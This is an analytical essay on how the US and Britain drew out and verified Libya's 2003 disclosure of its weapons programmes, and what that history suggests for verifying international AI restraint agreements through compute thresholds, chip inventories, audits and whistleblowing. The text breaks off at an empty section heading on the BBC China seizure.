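# Libya's verified renunciation as an analogy for AI restraint and verification agreements

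## How Libya was brought to disclose its weapons programmes

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, keep only its shorter-range missiles, and let foreign inspectors verify this. Muammar Qaddafi had ruled the country since a coup in 1969, and the United States had listed it as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1979. The announcement followed nine months of secret talks with American and British intelligence officers. The full text appears in *Letter dated 19 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative*, sent by Libya's ambassador to the United Nations, Ali Abdussalam Treky (2003). In it, the government said it had decided "of its own free will" to eliminate the materials, equipment and programmes concerned. It promised to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives wider rights of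 access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear material and facilities.

Many arms agreements cap what each side may have, but Libya's renunciation was a public promise to give up whole programmes. Its government had denied having a nuclear weapons programme as late as January of the same year. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence face a difficulty that the American and British officers faced in Tripoli. No one can check a declaration until a party makes one, and that party usually has reasons to leave things out.

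Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In a restraint agreement, states or companies limit or stop the development of more capable AI. For example, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how a few leading countries might require an independent safety auditor to approve any training run with certain high-risk characteristics. Baker concentrates on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, because it looks the most feasible to verify. Baker draws lessons from nuclear arms control in general, and the parallels with Libya's disclosure are inferences from the history rather than Baker's claims.

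### What there was to disclose

Uranium can fuel a bomb only after enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Libya had chosen to enrich with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked in groups called cascades and fed with uranium hexafluoride. The political scientist Reid Pauly traces the purchases in *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how the United States and Britain coerced Libya. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 metric tons of uranium concentrate from Niger and declared only 1,000 of them to the IAEA. In 1997 it ordered twenty complete centrifuges of an older type, and most of the parts for 200 more, from the black-market network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In late 2001 or early 2002 the head of the Libyan programme, Matuq Matuq, paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges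 of a more advanced type. The offer included blueprints for a Chinese warhead.

Very little of Libya's centrifuge programme worked. By 2002 Libya had one cascade of nine machines in operation and two larger ones, of nineteen and sixty-four, partly built. Its two successful centrifuge tests that year used no uranium. Officials at the White House's *Press Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2003) told reporters that the visiting experts had seen complete centrifuges and thousands of parts, but no running cascade and no enrichment plant. These accounts may differ only because they describe different times, since the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, described a pilot enrichment facility that Libya had already dismantled.

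The chemical programme was further along. Libya had about 25 tons of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and more than 3,000 unfilled munitions. It also had Scud B missiles and, with North Korean help, a production line for the longer-range Scud C. It admitted only that it had intended to pursue biological weapons in the past.

Historians disagree about how substantial Libya's nuclear programme was. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials before the regime fell, thinks it "better described as a plan than a program", and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, judged in December 2003 that Libya was still several years from a weapon. Pauly replies that Qaddafi believed in the programme and kept funding it. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* calls the regime's estimate of its progress unrealistic, but points out that officials who believed it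 also believed that they were surrendering a near-term weapon. Their belief matters more to the question of disclosure than the programme's technical progress does, because a government guards what it thinks is valuable, and Pauly's evidence indicates that officials in Tripoli thought the programme was valuable.

### From March to September: visits, but no inspections

American officials had raised Libya's weapons programmes with its government before 2003 without result. William Burns, the diplomat who led talks with Libya in 2001 and 2002, recalls telling Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, that Washington had "solid evidence" of active weapons programmes. He did not present the evidence, and the Libyans kept denying the programmes. In January 2003 Libya's foreign minister publicly dismissed such concerns as "CIA propaganda".

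The approach in March therefore came from the Libyan side. Kusa and Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam contacted MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, through a channel that the agencies had set up to deal with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. They said they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons, and they asked the British to bring in the Americans. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) gives the fullest short chronology of what followed. William Tobey served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials. By his account, Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed at Camp David in late March to use their intelligence services to test whether Libya was serious. The CIA gave the job to Stephen Kappes, a senior officer in its clandestine branch.

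At the first three-way meeting, in mid-April, Kusa was coy at first but conceded that Libya had violated nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that Libya would eliminate the programmes, asked for a "sign of good faith", and did not mention verification. Kappes answered that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify. A second meeting in late May went the same way, with Saif making the demands. A third, in August, brought no progress on verification either, only an invitation to see Qaddafi himself.

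Qaddafi received Kappes and his British colleague in early September, in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He began with a tirade that lasted about 15 minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". According to Pauly, when Kappes asked about the weapons, Qaddafi angrily denied having any. Tobey writes that he grew agitated at the word "inspections" but allowed that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable. Nobody set a date for a visit. After six months, the two governments had a general confession from Kusa, a denial from Qaddafi, and no access to any site.

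### The cargo and the recording

In early October American and British intelligence had a ship bound for Libya, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. On 7 October the British told the Libyans about the discovery. Accounts differ on who delivered the news. Tobey mentions a single British intelligence officer. Pauly writes that Mark Allen of MI6 flew with Kappes, but his list of the year's meetings names only Allen. It seems more likely that Allen went alone, since Tobey interviewed Kappes and does not place him there.

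The Libyans did not deny the cargo, and said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They admitted only to the containers, for which there was already evidence. But Libya now agreed to a date for a visit, and a joint technical team arrived on 19 October for ten days.

The two governments' handling of the seizure mattered as well as the seizure itself. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, knew about the ship but not about the talks, and planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure. The CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. Saif later said that the discreet handling persuaded his father that the Americans and British were acting in good faith and not building a pretext for war.

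The October visit went badly at first. The Libyan specialists had not been told why the foreigners were there or on whose authority, and some suspected that Qaddafi was testing their loyalty. The visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave, which won them grudging concessions. When the Libyans showed them one version of the Scud missile, they replied, "Fine, now where are your SCUD Cs?" Tenet recalled that Libyan officials at first failed to declare key missile facilities, but disclosed several dozen, including the secret Scud C production line, when confronted with what the visitors already knew. The Libyans also gave new information about chemical weapons, but maintained that they had only ever wanted nuclear power, not nuclear weapons.

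The Libyans could still use that defence because centrifuges can make fuel for power stations as well as for bombs. The containers from the BBC China proved that Libya was buying enrichment equipment, but not what it was for. On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes produced evidence that could establish its purpose, a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing centrifuges and plans for enrichment in Casablanca in February 2002. British journalists found a Libyan transcript of the hotel meeting after Qaddafi's fall, and Pauly draws on it. Kappes told Kusa that his side knew "everything that was talked about", down to ten tons of uranium, and handed over a disc which he said proved a military purpose. He remarked that in other circumstances the American secretary of state might have presented such material at the United Nations, as he had done with Iraq. Kappes then returned to the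 subject of better relations. He also delivered a personal message from Bush. The Libyans agreed to a second visit.

Libya disclosed more during the second visit by American and British experts, from 1 to 12 December 2003. The Libyans acknowledged a nuclear weapons programme, the purchase of uranium hexafluoride, and their stocks of mustard agent, smaller quantities of nerve agent and the weapons meant to deliver them. They also handed over the warhead designs they had acquired from A.Q. Khan.

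### What Libya would say in public

Libya had admitted its weapons programmes in private but had to be pressed to do so in public. On 16 December six Libyans, led by Kusa and two ambassadors, met American and British officials at the Travellers Club in London. They wanted to start with lifting sanctions. Their three-paragraph draft did not say that Libya had any banned weapons or programmes, let alone that it would give them up. Robert Joseph of the National Security Council cut them off, saying, "That's not what we're here to talk about." After six hours they accepted specific statements about each category of weapon.

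Qaddafi still had to agree, and he hesitated because American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein three days before the London meeting. Blair telephoned him and told him that Libya had to say clearly that it had weapons programmes and would eliminate them, and promised that London and Washington would respond well to such a statement. Pauly gives two dates for the call, 17 December in the narrative and 18 December in the list of meetings. The 18th is better supported. Tobey puts the call at around noon that day. McSmith (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, a newspaper reconstruction from the following Sunday, places it on the Thursday, which was the 18th, and The Independent's *Revealed* places it two days after the London meeting and one day before the announcement.

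The Libyans then sent two alternative drafts, which presented the decision as compliance with treaties and left out the dismantling of particular programmes. Washington and London rejected both. According to McSmith, one of the last disagreements was over Washington's insistence on adding "programmes" to the Libyan offer of "materials and equipment". The addition mattered because a promise to hand over only equipment would leave the organisation, staff and plans in place.

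Even the version that all sides accepted on 19 December is guarded, and Libya had told the visiting experts much more than it was willing to disclose publicly. The statement refers to programmes "that might be used to produce internationally banned weapons", and gives centrifuges and "containers for transporting chemicals" as examples. It omits a warhead design and 25 tons of mustard agent.

### Did Libya admit only what its opponents already knew?

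Pauly finds that throughout these months Libya kept "confessing only what coercers knew already". The events from September to November fit this pattern well. Libya denied accusations that came without evidence. When confronted with the containers, it admitted to them and allowed a first visit. When confronted with the recording, it dropped its story about nuclear power.

Tobey's chronology mostly agrees, but this is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Pauly relies on Tobey's recollections for much of the narrative, and Tobey relies on Tenet's memoir and on former officials, none of them Libyan, who had reason to think well of their own intelligence work. Libya's own account puts more emphasis on reassurance. The Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reprints a statement in which the Libyans say that after the Lockerbie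 settlement they satisfied themselves that there was no "secret agenda" against them. They also had a reason to prefer their version, since admitting that they had been found out would have been more humiliating.

Two details in the record do not fit easily with the word "only". The first is Kusa's remark in April, when he conceded wholesale treaty violations months before anyone had shown him a shipping container or a disc. But he named no site, quantity or supplier, so the other side had nothing to inspect. The pattern seems to hold for admissions specific enough for an inspector to follow up.

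The December disclosures are less clear-cut, because accounts differ on whether Libya revealed more than its opponents already knew. Asked whether the extent of the weapons programmes had come as a surprise, an official at the White House briefing said that the chemical side had not, but that the Libyans "did have a much further advanced program" on the nuclear side. Tobey thinks the American assessment of the nuclear programme was "likely spot on", because it came from inside the Khan network. The commission that reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction also judged the Libyan case largely a success. Its report, excerpted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), compared assessments from before and after the disclosure and credited the agencies with good intelligence on the nuclear and missile programmes. These accounts may conflict less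 than they seem to. The official referred reporters to an intelligence expert on this point, and very few people in Washington had seen the Khan material, so the centrifuges could well have surprised someone who had not. Still, Pauly himself allows that some experts afterwards thought the programme more advanced than they had appreciated. By December, Libya was probably telling its visitors somewhat more than they could have proved.

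The best evidence for Pauly's pattern is that Libya withheld several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the interim government found after Qaddafi fell in 2011. Libya had declared its bulk agent and its empty shells, both of which the visitors saw. As far as Tobey can tell, no foreign service had noticed the filled munitions.

### Why knowledge worked as leverage

Intelligence affected how much Libya disclosed once talks had begun, but it does not explain why Libya came forward. The Arms Control Association reports that, soon after the announcement, a senior American intelligence official said the seizure of the ship could not have prompted Libya's decision, because the talks had already been going on for some time. How much the Iraq War contributed is a separate dispute.

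The containers and the recording helped bring Libya to disclose its programmes in two ways. First, Libya could no longer credibly deny the purchases, which the containers revealed, or their purpose, which the recording revealed. Second, confessing became less risky. The Libyans feared that whatever they admitted would become the case for attacking them. Once they saw that their opponents already had that case and had kept it private for weeks, a confession added little to the danger.

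The two effects can be combined in a simple calculation, though neither Pauly nor Tobey sets it out this way. Let *p* be the probability, as Libya's leaders see it, that the other side already knows about a hidden item. Let *L* be the harm to Libya of being caught in a lie, and *S* the harm of giving away a real secret. Denial has an expected harm of *pL*, because it does damage only if the other side knows. Confession has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*S*, because it gives something away only if the other side does not know. Confession is therefore better when *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *L*). If giving away a secret would do three times as much harm as being caught in a lie, the leaders should confess once they think it more than 75 per cent likely that the other side knows.

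Each time Kappes and Allen disclosed that they knew about an item, *p* for that item rose close to one. The disclosure must also have raised *p* for items that nobody had yet mentioned, because the Libyans could not tell how much else their opponents knew. Tenet similarly recalled thinking that the Libyans had to finish once they had started to talk, given what the Americans already knew. The two governments also lowered *S* by keeping the seizure out of the newspapers, which made a confession less likely to end in public disgrace or an attack. The case of the filled munitions is consistent with this account too, if Qaddafi's government judged, correctly, that nobody knew about them.

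Using intelligence as leverage depletes it, because acting on it can expose the sources. Before the seizure, the CIA warned Urs Tinner, its informant in the Khan network, that Khan would suspect a mole, and the US and British governments accepted that their sources would probably lose access. They could surprise the Libyans several times because they had spent years collecting intelligence. The IAEA had no comparable intelligence and had not known of the enrichment programme, although the United States had seen indications of one since the late 1990s.

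### What an AI counterpart would need

Baker describes the same division of labour in nuclear verification generally, where international inspectors check what a state declares and depend heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find what it does not. An AI restraint agreement could draw out hidden activity as the Americans and British did in Libya only if one party already knew much of what it was asking the other to admit.

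Part of that knowledge would be about hardware, namely roughly how many advanced chips a developer has acquired and where they are. Like the containers in October, this evidence could make it pointless to deny that a data centre exists. It would not show what the data centre is for, since the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a model that the agreement forbids. To rebut a claim of ordinary use, the questioner would need an equivalent of the Casablanca recording, such as logs of a training run or testimony from someone who worked on it. Model weights would be even harder to trace, because a copy can sit on ordinary storage and does not have to be shipped. Without such specifics, a government that accused a rival of secret training would be in about the same position as Burns in 2001, who had "solid evidence" that he did not show and a counterpart who kept denying the accusation.

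## How a declaration is checked, in Libya and in an AI agreement

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can start from what the declaration lists.

Libya's uranium concentrate illustrates the difference. In December 2003 Libya gave the IAEA a total for its imports, and documents from the two producers confirmed it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), a report to the agency's board, Libya needed several months to rearrange the drums of concentrate so that inspectors could count them. In July 2004 they counted 6,367, the number Libya had declared. They picked 160 at random to test for natural uranium, and another 23 to weigh and sample. If 2 per cent of the drums had held something else, a random test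 of 160 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling the store could not show that Libya had no uranium anywhere else, so the IAEA also needed evidence from outside the store.

### How inspectors tested Libya's account

Libya let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. Donald Mahley, who headed the verification and removal operations, contrasted this with the UN's experience in Iraq. Tobey quotes him as saying that his team got what it asked for, almost always quickly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which sums up nearly five years of work, also describes prompt access beyond what Libya's agreements required. Inspectors interviewed staff at military research institutes and workshops, including some from the missile programme.

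The IAEA could not settle every question through access alone. Environmental samples from Libya's centrifuge equipment contained particles of enriched uranium. Libya said that it had never enriched uranium and that the equipment had arrived contaminated, but the IAEA could not test this explanation in Libya. In May 2005 Pakistan handed over centrifuge components for comparison, and the agency's laboratory analysis of them supported Libya's explanation.

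Interviews outside Libya exposed gaps in the declaration. Libya's December 2003 history of the programme left out its dealings with the Khan network before the mid-1990s. Early in 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about these dealings. Libya then described a meeting with Khan in January 1984 and a later deal that had brought it drawings and some components. Former employees of a trading company also told inspectors that Libya had sought designs for other nuclear plants. In December 2006 Libya produced microfiches that included designs for a pilot plant to extract about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Libya blamed reorganisations for its missing paperwork, which may be true, but it supplied these details only after inspectors had heard of them elsewhere, much as it had in the 2003 talks.

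The evidence was better for the large centrifuge order of the early 2000s. Libya gave details of its payments to the network, which had suppliers in thirteen countries. Inspectors compared Libya's account with shipping documents, the equipment, and interviews with Libyan scientists and members of the network.

### The removals of January and March 2004

American and British teams began removing the programme while the IAEA was still investigating it. By Tobey's account, an American C-17 transport flew out two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the guidance sets for the Scud C missiles and the crucial parts of the centrifuges in January 2004. In March a ship took the bulkier items, including the Scud Cs and their launchers, a modular uranium conversion plant, 38 tons of high-strength steel and the remaining parts for thousands of centrifuges. The IAEA dates the removal of all the centrifuge parts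 to January, but Tobey's version seems more exact because it separates the urgent items from the bulky ones.

Removing the equipment also helped with verification. The IAEA could examine it in the United States to check whether Libya's declaration was complete. Inspectors had far less to watch in Libya afterwards, because restarting the programme would have meant buying the equipment again.

The chemical weapons were harder to remove. The teams supervised the destruction of the empty munitions, but all they could do with the bulk agent was gather it at a remote site in Libya. Almost a decade later, Libya had destroyed only about half of its agents and precursors.

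### The IAEA's verdict

In September 2008 the IAEA told its board that the issues it had reported were no longer outstanding. It concluded that Libya's statements about its nuclear programme "are not inconsistent with the Agency's findings". This wording expresses less confidence than "consistent", which the IAEA uses when a state's information is free of internal contradictions and agrees with the agency's findings and everything else the agency knows. The IAEA uses "not inconsistent" when it has no credible information against what the state says but too little information to confirm it, for example because the events happened long ago.

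| What Libya stated | The IAEA's finding in 2008 |
|---|---|
| How it bought advanced centrifuges from 2000 onwards | Consistent |
| The enriched particles came from foreign equipment | Consistent |
| It never acquired the means to make uranium hexafluoride | Consistent |
| It had no working centrifuge before 1992 | Not inconsistent |
| It received only about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride through the Khan network | Not inconsistent |
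| It took no concrete steps to use the warhead documents | Not inconsistent |

The statements judged "consistent" mostly concerned activities that had left equipment behind and had witnesses abroad. Libya's claim that it had never acted on the warhead documents mattered more than most of these, but inspectors could only look for signs of such work and report that they had found none.

Some of the programme remained unclear. The IAEA traced the route of the uranium hexafluoride but not its origin, because the impurities in it matched nothing in the agency's databases. It could not reconstruct the conversion experiments of the 1980s in detail. The numbering on the two boxes of microfiches suggested that other boxes were missing, and the designs lacked their most sensitive parts. The IAEA could confirm that Libya had not diverted any declared nuclear material, but in 2008 it was still working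 towards a conclusion about whether there were any undeclared material or activities.

### What the inspectors missed

The checks on Libya's declaration failed most clearly in missing the several hundred mustard-filled munitions that Qaddafi had kept back. *Libya Chemical Overview*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions two hidden sites that the new authorities reported after his fall.

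Accounts differ on whether this stockpile was loaded into munitions. In January 2012 inspectors from the OPCW, the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified newly declared mustard agent that was not loaded into munitions. They also judged a separate set of munitions, mainly artillery shells, to be chemical weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* describes the newly declared stocks as being in artillery projectiles and aerial bombs. These stocks brought Libya's total to 26.3 metric tons, so the hidden part was probably small compared with the roughly 25 tons already declared. However, Tobey points out that bulk agent has no battlefield use without munitions to deliver it, and Qaddafi had kept some munitions.

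American officials also suspected Libya of having a biological weapons programme, but nobody found one. The intelligence was probably mistaken. But the inspectors' failure to find a programme is weaker evidence that none existed than it seems, because they had missed the mustard shells despite equally good access.

Inspectors could not fully verify Libya's declaration, even though Libya had decided to disarm, opened its sites and let foreigners ship its equipment abroad. Declarations under an AI agreement would be harder to verify because the parties would want to keep most of what they have.

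### Declaring data centres and training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows what an AI declaration might contain. The treaty sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The prohibition would cover a run as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, estimated in the paper at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, gives a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

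Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At half that speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

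For each monitored run, the developer would report the code, data and expected FLOP to a joint technical body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The body could ask for data about the model at set points, and pause the run if the findings were alarming. Countries could also request inspections of other sites at short notice.

In an AI agreement, a list of chips would correspond to Libya's list of drums. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated compulsory hardware inventories as currently having low feasibility, because no central body has the power to demand them. A database of public information on models and hardware was rated highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's consent. Such a database could help expose an incomplete declaration.

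### What inspectors could verify now

Estimates of what is possible today differ largely because they rest on different assumptions. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. They assume that frontier training needs thousands of chips and that inspectors would have continuing physical access to them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres and inspectors may have to check military and intelligence uses without learning secrets. Under those assumptions, they judge that compliance with rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. At present a government can learn in broad terms how a rival is investing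 in computing and electricity, but it cannot reliably learn the details of the rival's computations.

Harack and colleagues propose that hardware in the developer's data centre produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The developer would later send the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. A program there would confirm that the data match the commitment, test them against the agreed rules and release only the result. Inspectors would also have to examine and monitor the original hardware, or a developer could route work around it. The commitments could come from security features already on some AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network. The researchers think governments might design and deploy such devices in as little as several months, but that using them at scale needs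 more research.

None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem in checking limits on AI research. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms and cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models. About half of those innovations had needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored, so developers could still do some important research without breaking the limit on clusters.

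Scher therefore relies mainly on people to find covert projects. Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are ready to use, while checking what chips are doing needs more research. One proposed check resembles the tracing of uranium particles in Libya. Inspectors would review training on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, and an unexplained one would be a sign of hidden work elsewhere. The people running a secret project would be tempted to use a large declared cluster to scale up what they had discovered.

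The number of people who can advance frontier AI is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is small enough for interviews and whistleblowing to be useful. But Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

### The audits due by the end of 2026

Outside checks on AI companies are beginning in a much weaker form. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place.

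The value of these audits depends largely on what the auditors may see and who controls their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out graded levels of assurance, calls for deep and continuing access, and discusses the risks of having the audited company pay. With such access, an auditor could test whether a company's statements about its own models and controls are correct, but not whether a country has declared all its data centres, because a company's auditor has no mandate to search for undeclared ones. The commitments that Stan lists also do not include showing the results to another government. The audits could train people and establish procedures that an international agreement might later use, but they fall far short of verifying one.

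### Why access is more dangerous for an AI developer

Closer inspection would help to catch cheating, but it could also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the direct cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if

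[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects the attempt. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what a successful cheat would gain. The left side includes *λ* because successful arming also reveals the cheating. If *λ* is 10 per cent and *G* is five times *S*, detection must be at least 44 per cent likely in each period to deter cheating. At the same *λ*, even certain detection will not deter cheating if *G* is more than ten times *S*.

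This condition applies to a deal that relies on the monitoring state's own intelligence. Opening sites to inspectors raises *τ*, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If any access sufficient to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, which had no weapons programmes left to hide, obstructed inspectors in the years before 2003 because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

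Libya is not one of their cases, but their reasoning suggests why the trade-off was milder there. Libya was giving up its nuclear programme, so inspectors visiting an emptied workshop would learn little that an enemy could use. The centrifuge designs were not worth keeping secret either, because they came from a network the CIA had already penetrated. Qaddafi did accept some risk by allowing visits to military institutes.

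A working AI laboratory has much more to lose from inspection than Libya did. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check the size of one run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and used, and what the workload is. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a leading company organises its training.

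Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can confirm what the monitor collected. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre attempts this separation. Daley regards its feasibility against a hostile state as conjecture, and thinks better analysis could make things worse, because a monitor could combine narrow compliance reports with satellite images, hiring and power use to infer much more than the reports contain. Fearing this, the inspected state would offer less data, and the monitor would become less certain and demand more. The neutral data centre would not prevent this, because it controls only the information that passes through it.

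### Why weights and methods cannot be shipped away

The removals from Libya left inspectors with less to monitor or take on trust. Handing over or deleting a copy of an AI model's weights would not do the same, because it does not show that no other copy exists. Checking a random sample of declared storage would not reveal copies kept elsewhere. Daley points out that detecting a prohibited run comes too late to serve as a warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

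Methods are even harder to take back. Scher notes that AI companies' algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them difficult to secure. Known methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and would fall below the monitoring threshold. They therefore propose restricting research as well as training.

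Libya's programme already had a small version of this problem. The IAEA placed the warhead documents under seal outside the country. But it also found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information was in electronic form, including material on weapon design, and that some members of the network held their own documents on making weapon components. The agency could not recall those files, but it could report that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or manufacture the components of a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement would have to depend on a similar shortage, and advanced chips are the scarce input that governments can most easily control.

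## Seizing centrifuge parts and controlling AI chips

Libya could pay for a centrifuge plant but could not build one, so its programme depended on deliveries from abroad. In October 2003, American and British intelligence exploited that dependence by having the ship BBC China stopped while it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Officials call seizing a shipment before it reaches the buyer "interdiction". Compute controls, which limit or track who gets advanced AI chips, rely on a similar dependence, because very few companies can make the chips.

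### Watching the Khan network

The CIA worked against the Khan network throughout George Tenet's seven years as director. With British help, it traced the network's front companies, finances and factories on three continents. According to Tobey, the agencies then faced a dilemma. Seizing a shipment would alert Khan, expose their sources and leave suppliers who could regroup, but if they kept watching, his customers would keep receiving equipment. Tenet wanted to wait until one operation could remove the network "both root and branch", and the CIA tried to limit the danger by watching Khan very closely.

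Waiting allowed Khan's sales to continue. According to Pauly in *They Will Laugh at Us*, American and British intelligence had identified Libya as a customer by about the start of 2002. The IAEA found that parts for Libya's advanced centrifuges began arriving in large quantities that December, ten months before the seizure. Tobey accepts that Iran, which was also buying from Khan, benefited from the trade. But the surveillance produced the recording of Khan and Matuq, without which the seized parts would have been much weaker evidence.

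Bush and Tenet moved against Khan first because a seizure would alert him. On 24 September 2003 Bush asked Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to see Tenet the next morning. In Musharraf's hotel suite in New York, Tenet laid out blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets. Khan was a national hero, and Tobey thinks a charge of treason would have damaged him more among Pakistanis than a charge of proliferation.

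### The cargo at Taranto

HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) reports that in late September the two intelligence services discovered that a freighter bound for Libya was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts worth tens of millions of dollars. The shipment was traced to Scope, a Malaysian engineering firm. According to a police statement reported by The Washington Times (2004), the wooden boxes in the containers bore Scope's name, and a Dubai-based businessman had acted as go-between.

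The ship had German owners. The German government consented to the diversion, and the shipping company helped with it. An American warship escorted the ship to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Italy agreed to an inspection at Taranto, where on 3 October officials removed five forty-foot containers that the manifest listed as "used machine parts". The ship then continued to Libya.

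The officials at Taranto had good intelligence, the owners' cooperation and the ship in harbour, but they still missed a container of parts for the advanced centrifuges. In May 2004 the IAEA disclosed that it had "escaped the attention" of the authorities and had reached Libya that March. Libya, which had renounced the programme by then, reported the container, and it has since left the country.

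A rival account circulated among diplomats in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. In this version, which the Mail & Guardian published, Qaddafi himself told the CIA about the shipment as a goodwill gesture. That seems unlikely, because he had angrily denied having any weapons programme a month earlier, and his officials kept claiming peaceful purposes well into November. His son also said the discreet handling of the seizure came as a relief, which would make little sense if Libya had arranged the discovery.

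### The dispute over the Proliferation Security Initiative

Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, five months before the seizure. Governments that join it promise to use their existing laws and capabilities to stop shipments of unconventional weapons and related materials. They also train together. His officials soon cited the BBC China as evidence that the initiative worked. John Bolton went further in 2004, saying the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm.

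Tenet wrote that the initiative had "almost nothing to do" with catching the ship. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* reports that John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, called the operation "separate" from the initiative and said it grew out of earlier work on the Khan network. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser and later secretary of state, had credited the initiative with stopping the shipment, but by the end of May 2005 she was describing the initiative only as the "framework for action".

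Kappes disagreed with his former director and said the initiative was the reason the ship could be brought into harbour at all. Tobey takes a position between the two. He thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative, but was easier because Germany and Italy were founding participants. In earlier cases, he writes, officials had often tracked a shipment and then lost it because the goods moved faster than the diplomacy.

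Tobey's view fits the evidence best. Boese points out that the initiative gave governments no new legal powers and Germany had stopped shipments before the initiative existed. Intelligence agencies found the cargo, and the initiative probably made it faster to get permission to act, which matters when a ship is already at sea. Tobey also says the Libyans were almost certainly watching the initiative and judging their chances of future purchases by it. This is plausible, but he offers no Libyan testimony.

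### What the seizure took from Libya
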